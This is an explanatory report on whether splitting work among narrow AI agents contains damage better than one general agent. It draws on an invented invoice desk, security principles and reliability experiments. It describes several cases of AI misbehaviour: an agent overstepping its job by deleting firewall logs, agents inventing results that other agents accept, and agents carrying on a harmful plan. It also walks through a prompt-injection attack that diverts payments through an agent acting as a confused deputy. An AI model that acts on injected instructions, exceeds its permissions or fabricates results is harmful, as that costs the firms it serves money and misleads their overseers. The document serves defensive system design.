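# Narrow single-task AI agents versus one general agent as a way to contain damage

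## What narrow and general agents are, and what containment means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. An organisation that wants agents to work on its systems can give the whole job to one general agent or divide it among several narrow agents that each do one part. People who favour dividing the job expect fewer errors, failures that are easier to trace, and less harm if an outsider gains control of an agent. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have for decades limited each program's permissions as much as they could. Whether it also works for language models has to be judged from evidence.

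### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model by itself takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers describe a set of tools to it, such as a mailbox search or a payment function. When the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of recent emails about an event. The agent makes a series of tool calls to search the mailbox, retrieve the messages and write the summary to a file.

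The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It matters for containment because it can refuse a request. A model is probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs, whereas a rule in the harness gives the same answer every time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a gatekeeper turned away 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker could exploit the remaining 1%. They want security to rest on fixed checks outside the model, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a model alone.

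A harness can only check actions it can interpret. A request to pay a named supplier 400 euros is easy to check against a rule, but a click at some point on a screen is much harder. Some browser agents issue only clicks and keystrokes.

When several agents share a job, the orchestrator is the agent that divides and assigns the work, and a sub-agent is an agent that receives part of it. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, a result or control to another. A system can also use ordinary software instead of an orchestrator to move work between agents in a fixed order.

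### An invoice desk with one agent and with three

In an invented example, a firm's suppliers send their invoices by email. For each invoice, someone has to read the email, check the amount against the contract and make the payment. The emails come from outside the firm, and anyone who knows the address can send one.

The firm could give all of this work to one general agent, meaning an agent that handles the whole task and has all the tools and permissions the task needs. It could instead set up three narrow agents, each handling one kind of subtask.

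| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | What it hands on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General agent | Emails, contracts, payment records | Read and send email, search contracts, make payments | Nothing, since it does the whole job |
| Reading agent | Emails and attached invoices | Fill in a form | Supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account |
| Checking agent | The form and the contracts | Approve or reject the form | The approved form |
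| Paying agent | Approved forms | Make payments | A record of the payment |

All three narrow agents may run on the same model, but each receives different text and has different tools. In this version, software carries the form from one agent to the next. If the firm added an orchestrator that read the emails and could also instruct the paying agent, much of the separation would be lost, even if the orchestrator had no payment password.

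### Four things a designer can narrow

The three agents in the table are narrow in several respects at once, and it helps to pull these apart.

An agent's instructions are the easiest thing to narrow. The paying agent's prompt describes only payments. This shapes what the model attempts, but it does not stop the model from doing something else if a mistake or a misleading text leads it there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario of this kind in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it published in May 2026 with five other cyber agencies, from the United States (two of them), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A company sets up an agent only to install software patches, but gives it write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent can do both, and does, because its permissions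 are broader than its job.

The second thing is tools and credentials. If the agent that reads email has no payment tool, nothing in an email can make it pay. The harness or the payment system enforces this limit, so it holds however the model behaves.

A designer can also restrict what an agent reads. The paying agent never reads emails, so text in an email can reach it only through what the other agents write on the form.

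Finally, the firm could specialise the model itself, by using a small model to read invoices or one trained only on invoices. This may change cost and accuracy, but it doesn't strictly limit what the agent can do, because a specialised model with a payment tool can still make a wrong payment.

An experiment can show different things depending on which of the four the researchers changed. If they split the instructions among several agents but left every agent with the same tools, the result is evidence about errors and hardly any evidence about containment. If they took permissions away from a single agent, they tested containment without dividing anything. If they changed several things at once, readers can't tell which change caused a difference in outcome.

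### How damage spreads on the invoice desk

In a prompt injection, someone tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by placing text in material the agent reads. On the invoice desk, an attached invoice could contain an instruction to send the money to a different account. The general agent that reads this instruction can also make payments, so if the model follows it, the money goes to that account.

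Blocking every outside instruction would not work, because agents often need to adjust to what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one entry in a software project's list of issues, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by the size of the change and its provenance, the record of where the information came from. The firm's agent could reasonably follow a supplier's emailed instruction to quote a new reference number, but not an instruction in the same email to pay into a new bank account.

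The outsider in this story has no right to make payments from the firm's account, but the agent does, and the outsider induces the agent to use that right. Security engineers call a highly privileged component a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf.

Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its function requires. Applying it to the general agent as a whole achieves little, because that agent has to read, check and pay. If the firm divides the job among narrow agents, each can have fewer permissions. The reading agent needs no access to money, and the paying agent needs no access to the mailbox.

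A firm could also apply least privilege by keeping one agent and letting the harness change its permissions from task to task. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is difficult. The developer of a single-purpose phone app can list its permissions in advance, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. With an agent, the right permissions become known only when the user states the task. In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on one numbered issue, so it needs access to that issue and its comment box and nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while text from outsiders is already in the model's context. Wiping that text first is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. A narrow agent is closer to the phone app, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect that dividing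 work among narrow agents makes least privilege easier to apply.

The blast radius is everything that can be damaged or disclosed once one agent errs or comes under an attacker's control, including through other agents. For the general agent, it includes the mailbox, the contracts and the firm's money. The reading agent can only produce a false form, but other agents act on that form. If the injected passage leads the reading agent to enter the attacker's bank account, the checking agent can stop the fraud by comparing the account with the one in the contract. If it compares only the amount, the paying agent receives an approved form and sends the money, becoming the confused deputy without ever seeing the email. The form does not record the account number's provenance, so the paying agent cannot tell from it that an outsider supplied the number. The blast radius of a narrow agent therefore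 depends on its own permissions and on what the next agent accepts without checking.

### The claim as its advocates put it

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends narrow agents in its design guidance for customers. In *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, AWS argues that because model outputs are unpredictable, an agent can be unpredictable in anything it is responsible for, so narrowing its responsibility gives it fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. AWS concludes that each agent should have one atomic function, which makes the unpredictable parts "more observable, testable, and containable".

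AWS recommends giving each agent a small set of tools, a fixed format for inputs and outputs, and a single prompt that describes one capability. Software rejects requests outside the agent's function before they reach the model. Each agent runs in its own environment with its own permissions. Developers test it on representative inputs, then track how often its output fits the format and how often it completes its task. This design narrows the instructions, tools and inputs but leaves the choice of model open.

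AWS gives no measurements for any of this, and it sells the services it recommends. It calls the single-purpose prompt the easiest constraint to enforce, which is hard to reconcile with the patching agent that deleted the logs. The case for separate permissions is much stronger. On the invoice desk, a form with the attacker's bank account fits the format and counts as a completed task, so neither of the two measures would change. Not all vendors build this way, and Microsoft has moved from many specialist agents to a few generalists.

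The six cyber agencies agree with much of the AWS advice but are more worried about the result. One of their scenarios resembles the invoice desk. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

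Against this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent minimal privileges and checking them at every request, not only at start-up. They want organisations to separate agents by function, strictly control handoffs between them, and segment systems to limit how far damage can spread. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would rule out using them to pay invoices.

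The same agencies describe how a divided system can fail. In one scenario, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets works alongside billing and refund agents. An attacker gets in through a scheduling component and moves from the first agent to the others, because the organisation separated the agents without properly separating their environments. In another, a small flaw in the orchestration makes planning, retrieval and execution agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, later agents accept them, and a harmful tool spreads its instructions from one agent to the next.

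AWS and the agencies differ on whether dividing work among agents makes failures easier to trace. AWS expects clear boundaries between agents to speed up the search for a fault. The agencies describe a chain of agents, each with a limited scope, that produces a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to determine which agent or design choice was responsible. Both could be right, depending on whether the logs have been combined, and the agencies recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents. Their scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that such failures are conceivable but not how common they are.

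### NIST's planned overlays

More specific official advice is being prepared in the United States, but it is late. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting, changing and adding controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* sets out separate plans for single agents and for multi-agent systems, in which several agents coordinate their actions. The overlays are voluntary.

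The project began with a concept paper in August 2025. In May 2026, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected a draft for agents in late summer or early autumn and final guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Slides from the same month, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), list one volume for all agent systems, so it is unclear whether the single-agent and multi-agent advice will stay separate. The guidance is meant to draw on more than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security.

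On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after a 29 September executive order directed federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI systems. As of the 20 October update, its page listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases but had no draft of either. The only outline was for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agent systems, with comments open until 18 December.

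### Reliability, traceability and containment

The case for narrow agents thus comes down to three questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The question of reliability is whether dividing a job among several agents makes errors less frequent. Theory can suggest which jobs split well, but the best test is a controlled experiment that gives the same tasks to one agent and to several, with the same model and the same total amount of computing. Otherwise, the several agents may do better only because they do more computing. Companies also report on agents they have in use. Those reports cover real work, but they seldom include a comparison group, and companies choose what to publish.

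Traceability is the ability to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. Researchers study it by searching recorded runs for the decisive mistake, or by having a model do so. These studies show how hard the search is when work is divided among agents. Showing whether the division makes the search easier or harder would also require runs of a general agent on the same tasks.

Containment means limiting how much an agent can damage or disclose once it errs or an attacker steers it. Experimenters attack test systems that have different permissions and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended effect. A low rate doesn't guarantee a small blast radius (the damage a single failure can do), since one success in a hundred may still empty a bank account. Incidents show how far damage went in real systems, including by routes no experimenter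 had thought to test, but nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble.

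## When dividing the work should help, in theory

### The precedent in software security

The case for narrow agents draws on least privilege, one of eight principles for protecting information on shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The main benefit they expected from it was that an accident or error would do less damage. They also expected that privileged programs would interact less, and that investigators would have fewer programs to audit if someone misused a privilege. That last point is an early form of the claim that divided systems are easier to trace.

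Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles are also relevant to agents. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because one deception is not enough to open it. Anything several users share can carry information between them, so designers should keep shared parts to a minimum. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all their principles as warnings and did not claim they were absolute.

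OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer, shows what the principle can achieve. Its server needs the machine's highest privileges for a few operations, such as signing with the machine's secret key. In early versions, the process that held those privileges also read everything that strangers sent over the network, so one programming error could give an attacker the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) described how to split the server. An unprivileged process now handles all network traffic and has no access to the machine's files until the user has logged in. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to a small monitor process.

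The monitor accepts only the requests in a short table. The set of valid requests changes as the login proceeds, and some requests work only once. If the monitor receives an invalid request, it shuts down. The unprivileged process can ask the monitor for a signature but can never obtain the signing key.

After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. If errors are equally common throughout the code, about two thirds of them can no longer give an attacker extra privileges. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws and concluded that the split contained all of them. One was in an outside compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The split changed about 2% of the existing lines and did not noticeably slow the program. The project later made the split mandatory, according to OpenSSH's documentation.

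The invoice desk copies this design, with the reading agent in place of the unprivileged process. But OpenSSH's monitor is ordinary code that compares a type number with a table, so the wording of a request can't make it grant an exception. Agents usually send each other prose, which can carry a prompt injection. Provos and colleagues expected attackers to target the interface between the two processes, so they kept it small and wanted it audited carefully. Nobody can list the valid requests in advance when the interface is English.

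A second difference is that the monitor does not run the code that reads network traffic, so a flaw in that code does not affect it. Three agents that run on the same model, however, share its weaknesses, so text that fools the reading agent may also fool the checking agent. A firm can restore some of the protection by making agents exchange forms with fixed fields. This keeps an attacker's sentences from reaching the paying agent, but a false account number can still get through.

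### What a handoff costs and what it saves

OpenSSH lost no information when its developers split it, because programs can pass data to each other in full. An agent that summarises its work for the next agent may leave something out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when dividing the work is worth this loss. In the model, a job is a chain of steps and succeeds only if every step does. A single agent keeps everything it has read and written in its context, and each new step becomes more likely to fail as that context grows. Anchan and Sen call these added failures the attention tax. If several agents share the job, each starts with a short, fresh context, but every agent after the first depends on a summary from the one before. They call the failures caused by these summaries the handoff tax.

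The losses from handoffs and from a longer context can be nearly equal. In a hypothetical three-step job, three narrow agents each succeed 95% of the time, and each of the two handoffs preserves what the next agent needs 97% of the time. The job then succeeds with probability 0.95³ × 0.97², or 81%. A general agent makes no handoffs, but each of its steps succeeds only 93% of the time because its context is longer, so it finishes the job with probability 0.93³, or 80%. If each handoff worked 96% of the time instead, the general agent would succeed slightly more often, 80% to 79%.

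Adding a fourth step of the same kind also puts the general agent ahead, by 74.8% to 74.3%, because the narrow agents now need a third handoff. Longer jobs therefore favour division only if the general agent's accuracy keeps falling as its context grows. If the general agent's fourth step succeeds 92% of the time, the narrow agents are slightly ahead again.

Anchan and Sen derive exact conditions under which dividing the work helps. They measure the risk of a step as minus the natural logarithm of its chance of success, so the risks of successive steps add up. Suppose each narrow agent does one step. As the job goes on, each step is riskier for the general agent than it would be for a fresh agent. If this difference in risk per step eventually exceeds the risk of one handoff, there is a crossover, a job length from which the divided system is always more likely to succeed. If it never does,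 one-step agents are not more likely to succeed at any job length.

When the cost of a step rises in a straight line with the length of the context, one-step agents win once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the loss from a handoff, s is the length of the summary, k is the amount of text that each step adds, and λ is the extra loss per unit of text. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger (a list of transactions with a running balance). They assume, as plausible values, that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, that the general agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the twenty-second transaction, and that a handoff loses about 2%. The formula gives 21.5, so the general agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions and the one-step agents do better on longer ones.

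Handing off after every transaction is too often, though. The best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/λk), which is between four and five in this example. With the same values, two agents that handle four transactions each already beat one agent on a ledger of eight. Agents that take several steps each can beat a single agent even where one-step agents never would, because one handoff avoids the accuracy lost to a longer context on all of those steps. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length at all, handoffs can only hurt, and one agent is at least as good at any length.

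Anchan and Sen tested the model on such ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model. They measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much a handoff lost. They calculated from these measurements that a chain of agents, each taking five transactions, should overtake a single agent at 10 transactions. They then ran both designs on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths and counted how often each design got the final balance exactly right.

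| Transactions | One agent | Chain of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain won each time, as predicted. But all three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test the prediction that a single agent would win on shorter ledgers. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after the runs, and their estimate of the harm from handoffs is so uncertain that it could be zero. A fresh context also didn't correct errors that an agent inherited. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the balance. In the chain, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, almost entirely because the balance was already wrong when the agent received it.

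The size of the attention tax depends on what counts as a failure. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. With 63,000 tokens (word fragments) of this text, the model made about as many arithmetic errors as it did without it, but it left out the required answer line in about a quarter of its responses, up from none. A person might not mind the omission, but software that expects the line would reject those responses.

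This model doesn't require a second agent. As Anchan and Sen point out, a single agent that summarises its work and clears its context gets the same benefit at the same price. A firm could therefore get the full gain in reliability while leaving every permission with one agent, which would not help contain damage.

### Why one agent should win if it uses its context perfectly

A theorem called the data processing inequality explains why a single agent has the advantage when a long context does it no harm. It holds that processing information cannot increase what the information reveals about something else. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that several agents would pass on instead. Since the agents produce M from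 C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Put less formally, an agent with the full text can do anything that an agent with the summary can do, since it could write the same summary and work from that. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore at least as good.

This assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela represent imperfect use by giving the agent a damaged copy of the context. The theorem then no longer determines which agent does better, because a good summary may preserve more about the answer than the damaged copy does. Their measurements on multi-step reasoning questions broadly fit this. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing new. If a sub-agent runs a search that the single agent never ran, its report doesn't derive from C and the inequality doesn't apply.

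The theorem and the ledger results are compatible because Tran and Kiela's proof describes an agent whose performance doesn't suffer from a long context, while the agent in the ledger test failed on most steps once its context passed 36,000 tokens.

The inequality also implies a benefit of dividing the work. The paying agent on the invoice desk can learn no more about an attacker's email than the form reveals, so a narrow handoff keeps out hostile instructions as well as useful details.

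### Expected loss on the invoice desk

A simple way to compare designs for containment is to multiply the chance that an attacker takes control of an agent by the value of everything the attacker can then reach. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a malicious email takes control of the agent that reads it. Misuse of what the reading agent can reach would cost the firm €10,000, and misuse of payments would cost €100,000.

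An attacker who controls the general agent can reach everything, so the expected loss is 0.02 × (10 + 100), or 2.2. If the firm divides the work, an attacker who controls the reading agent can directly reach only what is worth 10, which contributes 0.2. The payments are at risk only if the reading agent can use the forms it fills in to steer the paying agent. If q is the chance that it can, this adds 0.02 × q × 100, and the total is 0.2 + 2q.

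| q | Expected loss with divided work | Expected loss with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Dividing the work reduces the expected loss by a factor of eleven if the separation is perfect, but not at all if the paying agent acts on whatever the reading agent sends. Experiments on the messages between agents measure something close to q.

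On the invoice desk, q is the chance that both agents that handle a form after the reading agent accept it when it is false. If each accepts a false form one time in five and they fail independently, q is 0.04 and the expected loss is 0.28. If they run on the same model and accept the same false forms, q is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.6. In Anchan and Sen's reliability model, too, a checker catches fewer mistakes when it shares the causes of the original error.

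The formula does not include the number of agents. If the firm kept its general agent but had the payment software compare every account with the contract, a false payment would get through with some probability q, and the expected loss would again be 0.2 + 2q. Dividing the work is better only if it makes q smaller than the software check could. That seems most likely when the check requires judgement, because a separate agent can judge the payment without having read the attacker's email.

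The calculation also assumes that dividing the work leaves the 2% unchanged. If the firm saves money by using a weaker model to read the emails, the chance of compromise may rise. With q at 0.5, dividing the work no longer lowers the expected loss once that chance reaches about 3.7%. The expected loss is also only an average, and unless q is zero, an attacker may still take the full 110. A firm that could not survive such a loss also needs a hard limit on payments.

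### What an agent can reach through others

In a larger system, an attacker may pass through several agents before reaching anything valuable. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege does not account for this because it treats each agent's permissions separately. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access. Parisel proposes a wider rule, least autonomy, which considers the combined effect of an agent's permissions and those of the agents it can influence.

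To apply the rule, an organisation draws a map of its agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Message links run both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks can reply with hostile instructions. The map includes only links between agents whose permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, with more weight for sensitive systems. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents reachable along the arrows can do.

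A system satisfies least autonomy if each agent's effective autonomy stays within a set limit, the organisation has explicitly authorised every arrow on the map, and the map contains no dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

On the invoice desk, the arrows would run from the reading agent to the checking agent and then to the paying agent, if their systems are far enough apart to count. The reading agent's effective autonomy would then include making payments, although it has no payment tool. In terms of the loss calculation, the map treats q as 1 where there is an arrow and 0 elsewhere. Parisel presents this as a deliberately cautious worst case. An organisation can use the map to see which handoffs need a check, but not whether the check works, because well-guarded and unguarded handoffs produce the same arrow. Parisel applies the theory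 only to an invented company, and an organisation using it has to choose the limits itself.

### When a failure spreads

An agent that has adopted a harmful plan may pass it to other agents, which may pass it on again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread with the mathematics of epidemics, using R₀ for the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. In the simplest version, R₀ is the number of agents to which an affected agent passes work before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the plan.

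If R₀ is below 1, the spread dies out after affecting an average of 1/(1 − R₀) agents, including the first. For example, if each affected agent passes work to three others and one recipient in five adopts the plan, R₀ is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 agents. If two in five adopt it, R₀ is 1.2, and a single failure may spread to a substantial share of the agents in a large system.

Dividing work creates more handoffs, which tends to raise R₀, but how the agents are connected matters more than their number. On the invoice desk, each agent passes a form to at most one other, so R₀ cannot exceed 1 and at worst all three agents are affected. An orchestrator that writes to fifty sub-agents can spread a bad plan to all of them at once, and so can a folder that all of them read. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in shared parts, and developers may not know that the parts are shared. Wu and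 colleagues started two supposedly separate environments using the default settings of a common tool for coding agents, and found that one could read data from the other.

In a large system, rare failures become likely. If an agent goes wrong by itself once in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one such failure. Whether a failure spreads to other agents is much harder to predict. In Wu and colleagues' main tests, agents that found a harmful plan in their history carried on with it 40% to 95% of the time. Those rates cover a single handoff, and estimating R₀ would also require knowing how often agents in a particular system contact one another and how quickly they recover.

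### How much a handoff should carry

The same change to handoffs can improve the result of the reliability model and worsen that of the loss calculation. Suppose the firm lets the reading agent add a free-text note to each form. More useful detail gets through, so handoffs succeed 99% of the time instead of 97%, and the success rate of the three-step job rises from 81% to 84%. But the note can also carry an attacker's argument for making the payment. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as a result, the expected loss triples, from 0.4 to 1.2.

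We cannot predict from theory how much q rises when agents exchange prose, because that depends on how well a particular model resists instructions in a particular kind of message. q can also change for the same system, because an attacker can try many emails and keep using whichever works best. A rate measured on one set of attacks may therefore be too low for the next.

Anchan and Sen predict that as models get better at using long contexts, a single agent will remain the better choice for longer jobs. That would weaken the reliability argument for dividing work but not the security argument, since an agent that reads perfectly can still act on a malicious email if its permissions allow it.

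### Bounded services or one general system

Before today's agents existed, Drexler (2019) made a similar argument about far more capable AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expected people to build many AI services, each performing a bounded task, and to combine them, with some services coordinating others. A translation system, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world, but its only job is to turn one text into another. Drexler disputed the common assumption that advanced AI would be one general agent pursuing its own goals, and saw "no compelling value" in building one, because the combined services could eventually do everything it could, including develop new services.

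Drexler also thought competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI systems. Speed matters less for these decisions than for tactical ones, the stakes are higher, and people can judge a system's advice before acting on it.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that the services would stay bounded. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. Ngo's example was writing the reply itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revising it. If many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build them once in a single system. Companies will also save money by removing people from the process once those people can no longer improve on the services' recommendations. Ngo summed up the problem as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine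 into something "competitive with unified agents".

Ngo's point about coordination applies most directly to the systems that companies build today. Something has to decide which services to use for a new task and how to combine their results. That takes a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan for a long time, qualities Drexler hoped to avoid concentrating in one place. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagree mainly about whether such a system could compete. Ngo accepted that a system of services would probably be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent of similar ability.

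Later events give each of them some support. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the general model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything Drexler had expected. A commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, recalls that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it act by itself. The commenter expects competition to keep encouraging such attempts, because systems that can act are more useful. This is evidence that people want AI systems to act, but weaker evidence that they want one system to hold every permission.

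An orchestrator can be very capable and still have no means of making a payment. On the invoice desk, that separation lasts only as long as the firm accepts that every check delays some legitimate invoices. A manager who wants to speed things up can let the orchestrator approve forms itself, which would undo most of the separation.

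## Experiments that compare one agent with several on reliability

In theory, dividing a job among several agents reduces errors when a single agent would lose track of a long context, but every handoff can lose information. Several research groups have tested which effect is larger by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team. Most gave the team the same tools as the single agent, so their experiments test reliability but not how well the division contains damage.

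### The Google and MIT study

Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the largest of these comparisons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a December preprint, covered 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one agent system design and one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, extended the study to 260 configurations and from four benchmarks to six. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

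The study compares five designs. The success rates and turns below are averages over the original four benchmarks.

| Design | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one continuous context | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work in parallel without contact, and a last step combines their results | 37.0% | 11.4 |
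| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and reviews what they return | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Three agents exchange and criticise results for three rounds, then settle on an answer | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs sub-agents, which also have some direct contact | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues gave all five designs the same task prompts and tools, so the designs differed in how agents divided the work and what each agent read, but not in what any agent was allowed to do.

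They also tried to match the computing budgets. A team had to split its budget among its members, while the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. Actual use was probably still unequal. The single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised team, and the two solved almost the same share of tasks, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed, with at most 10 per task for a single agent and 45 in total for the sub-agents of a centralised team. Because a team probably used more computing, it is more striking when it does worse than one agent and less striking when it does better.

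### Gains on divisible tasks, losses on sequential ones

On average, the designs in which agents communicate did about as well as a single agent, but the results on individual benchmarks differed much more.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 32% | 32% | 35% |
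| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

On the finance questions, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with competitors. All four team designs beat the single agent, even the independent one. The much-quoted "81% improvement" is the centralised team's relative gain, which is 28 percentage points in absolute terms. In PlanCraft, every action changes the materials that are left, so each step depends on the exact result of the previous one. All four team designs did far worse than a single agent on these tasks, and the independent agents solved only 17% of them.

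Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether subtasks can run in parallel. Complexity alone does not explain it, because the two benchmarks score almost the same on their complexity scale (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft). But they calibrated that scale partly on how well teams of agents had performed, so it is not an independent measure. The explanation is plausible but rests on one clear example of each kind of task.

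Invoices are independent of each other, so a firm's invoice desk could split them among several general agents working in parallel, but each agent would need access to both the mailbox and the money. Limiting permissions requires separate agents for reading, checking and paying, which have to work in sequence. The sequence is short and each handoff has a fixed form, so it need not do as badly as the Minecraft teams, but the gains on the finance questions are no reason to expect it to do better than one agent.

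Dividing the work also changed the kinds of errors. Single agents left out something they had established earlier in 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator that combined the sub-agents' results cut this to 8%. But agents in teams made coordination errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading each other's messages or claiming the same subtask. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with a centralised team and 12.4% with a hybrid one.

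### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from the ability of the language model, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They then calculated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Above that level, there is less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination stays the same.

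They checked this threshold on the two benchmarks they added after the preprint, SWE-bench Verified (real bugs from software projects) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of cases. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 35% in its best team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and at most 55% in a team. The exception was GPT-5, which fixed 65% alone and 70% in a decentralised team.

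Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Comparing a single agent with the best of four teams also favours the teams, because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high. This bias weakens the evidence that teams help below the threshold. Most teams lost above the threshold despite this advantage, which strengthens the evidence that they don't help there.

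Several of the preprint's other results became weaker as the study grew.

| | Preprint, 2025 | Later version, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Variation in results that the model predicts (cross-validated R²) | 51% | 37% |
| Held-out cases where it picks the best design | 87% | 87% |
| Extra cost of teams on tasks with many tools | p < 0.001 | p = 0.205 under a stricter test |
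| Greater spread of errors on tasks with many tools | p = 0.007 | p = 0.332 |

The stricter test accounts for the similarity between results from the same benchmark, which leaves only six independent groups of data. The threshold depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and this interaction is no longer significant under the stricter test (p = 0.105). The single agent's score by itself still predicts performance (p = 0.004), but this may be partly because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which fits the evidence.

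The rule depends on a model's score on a task, not on how new the model is. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues also tested three models they had not used to fit the equation. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model with the highest score alone gained the least from a team, which is consistent with the threshold. The equation did less well, because it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and that design was best for none.

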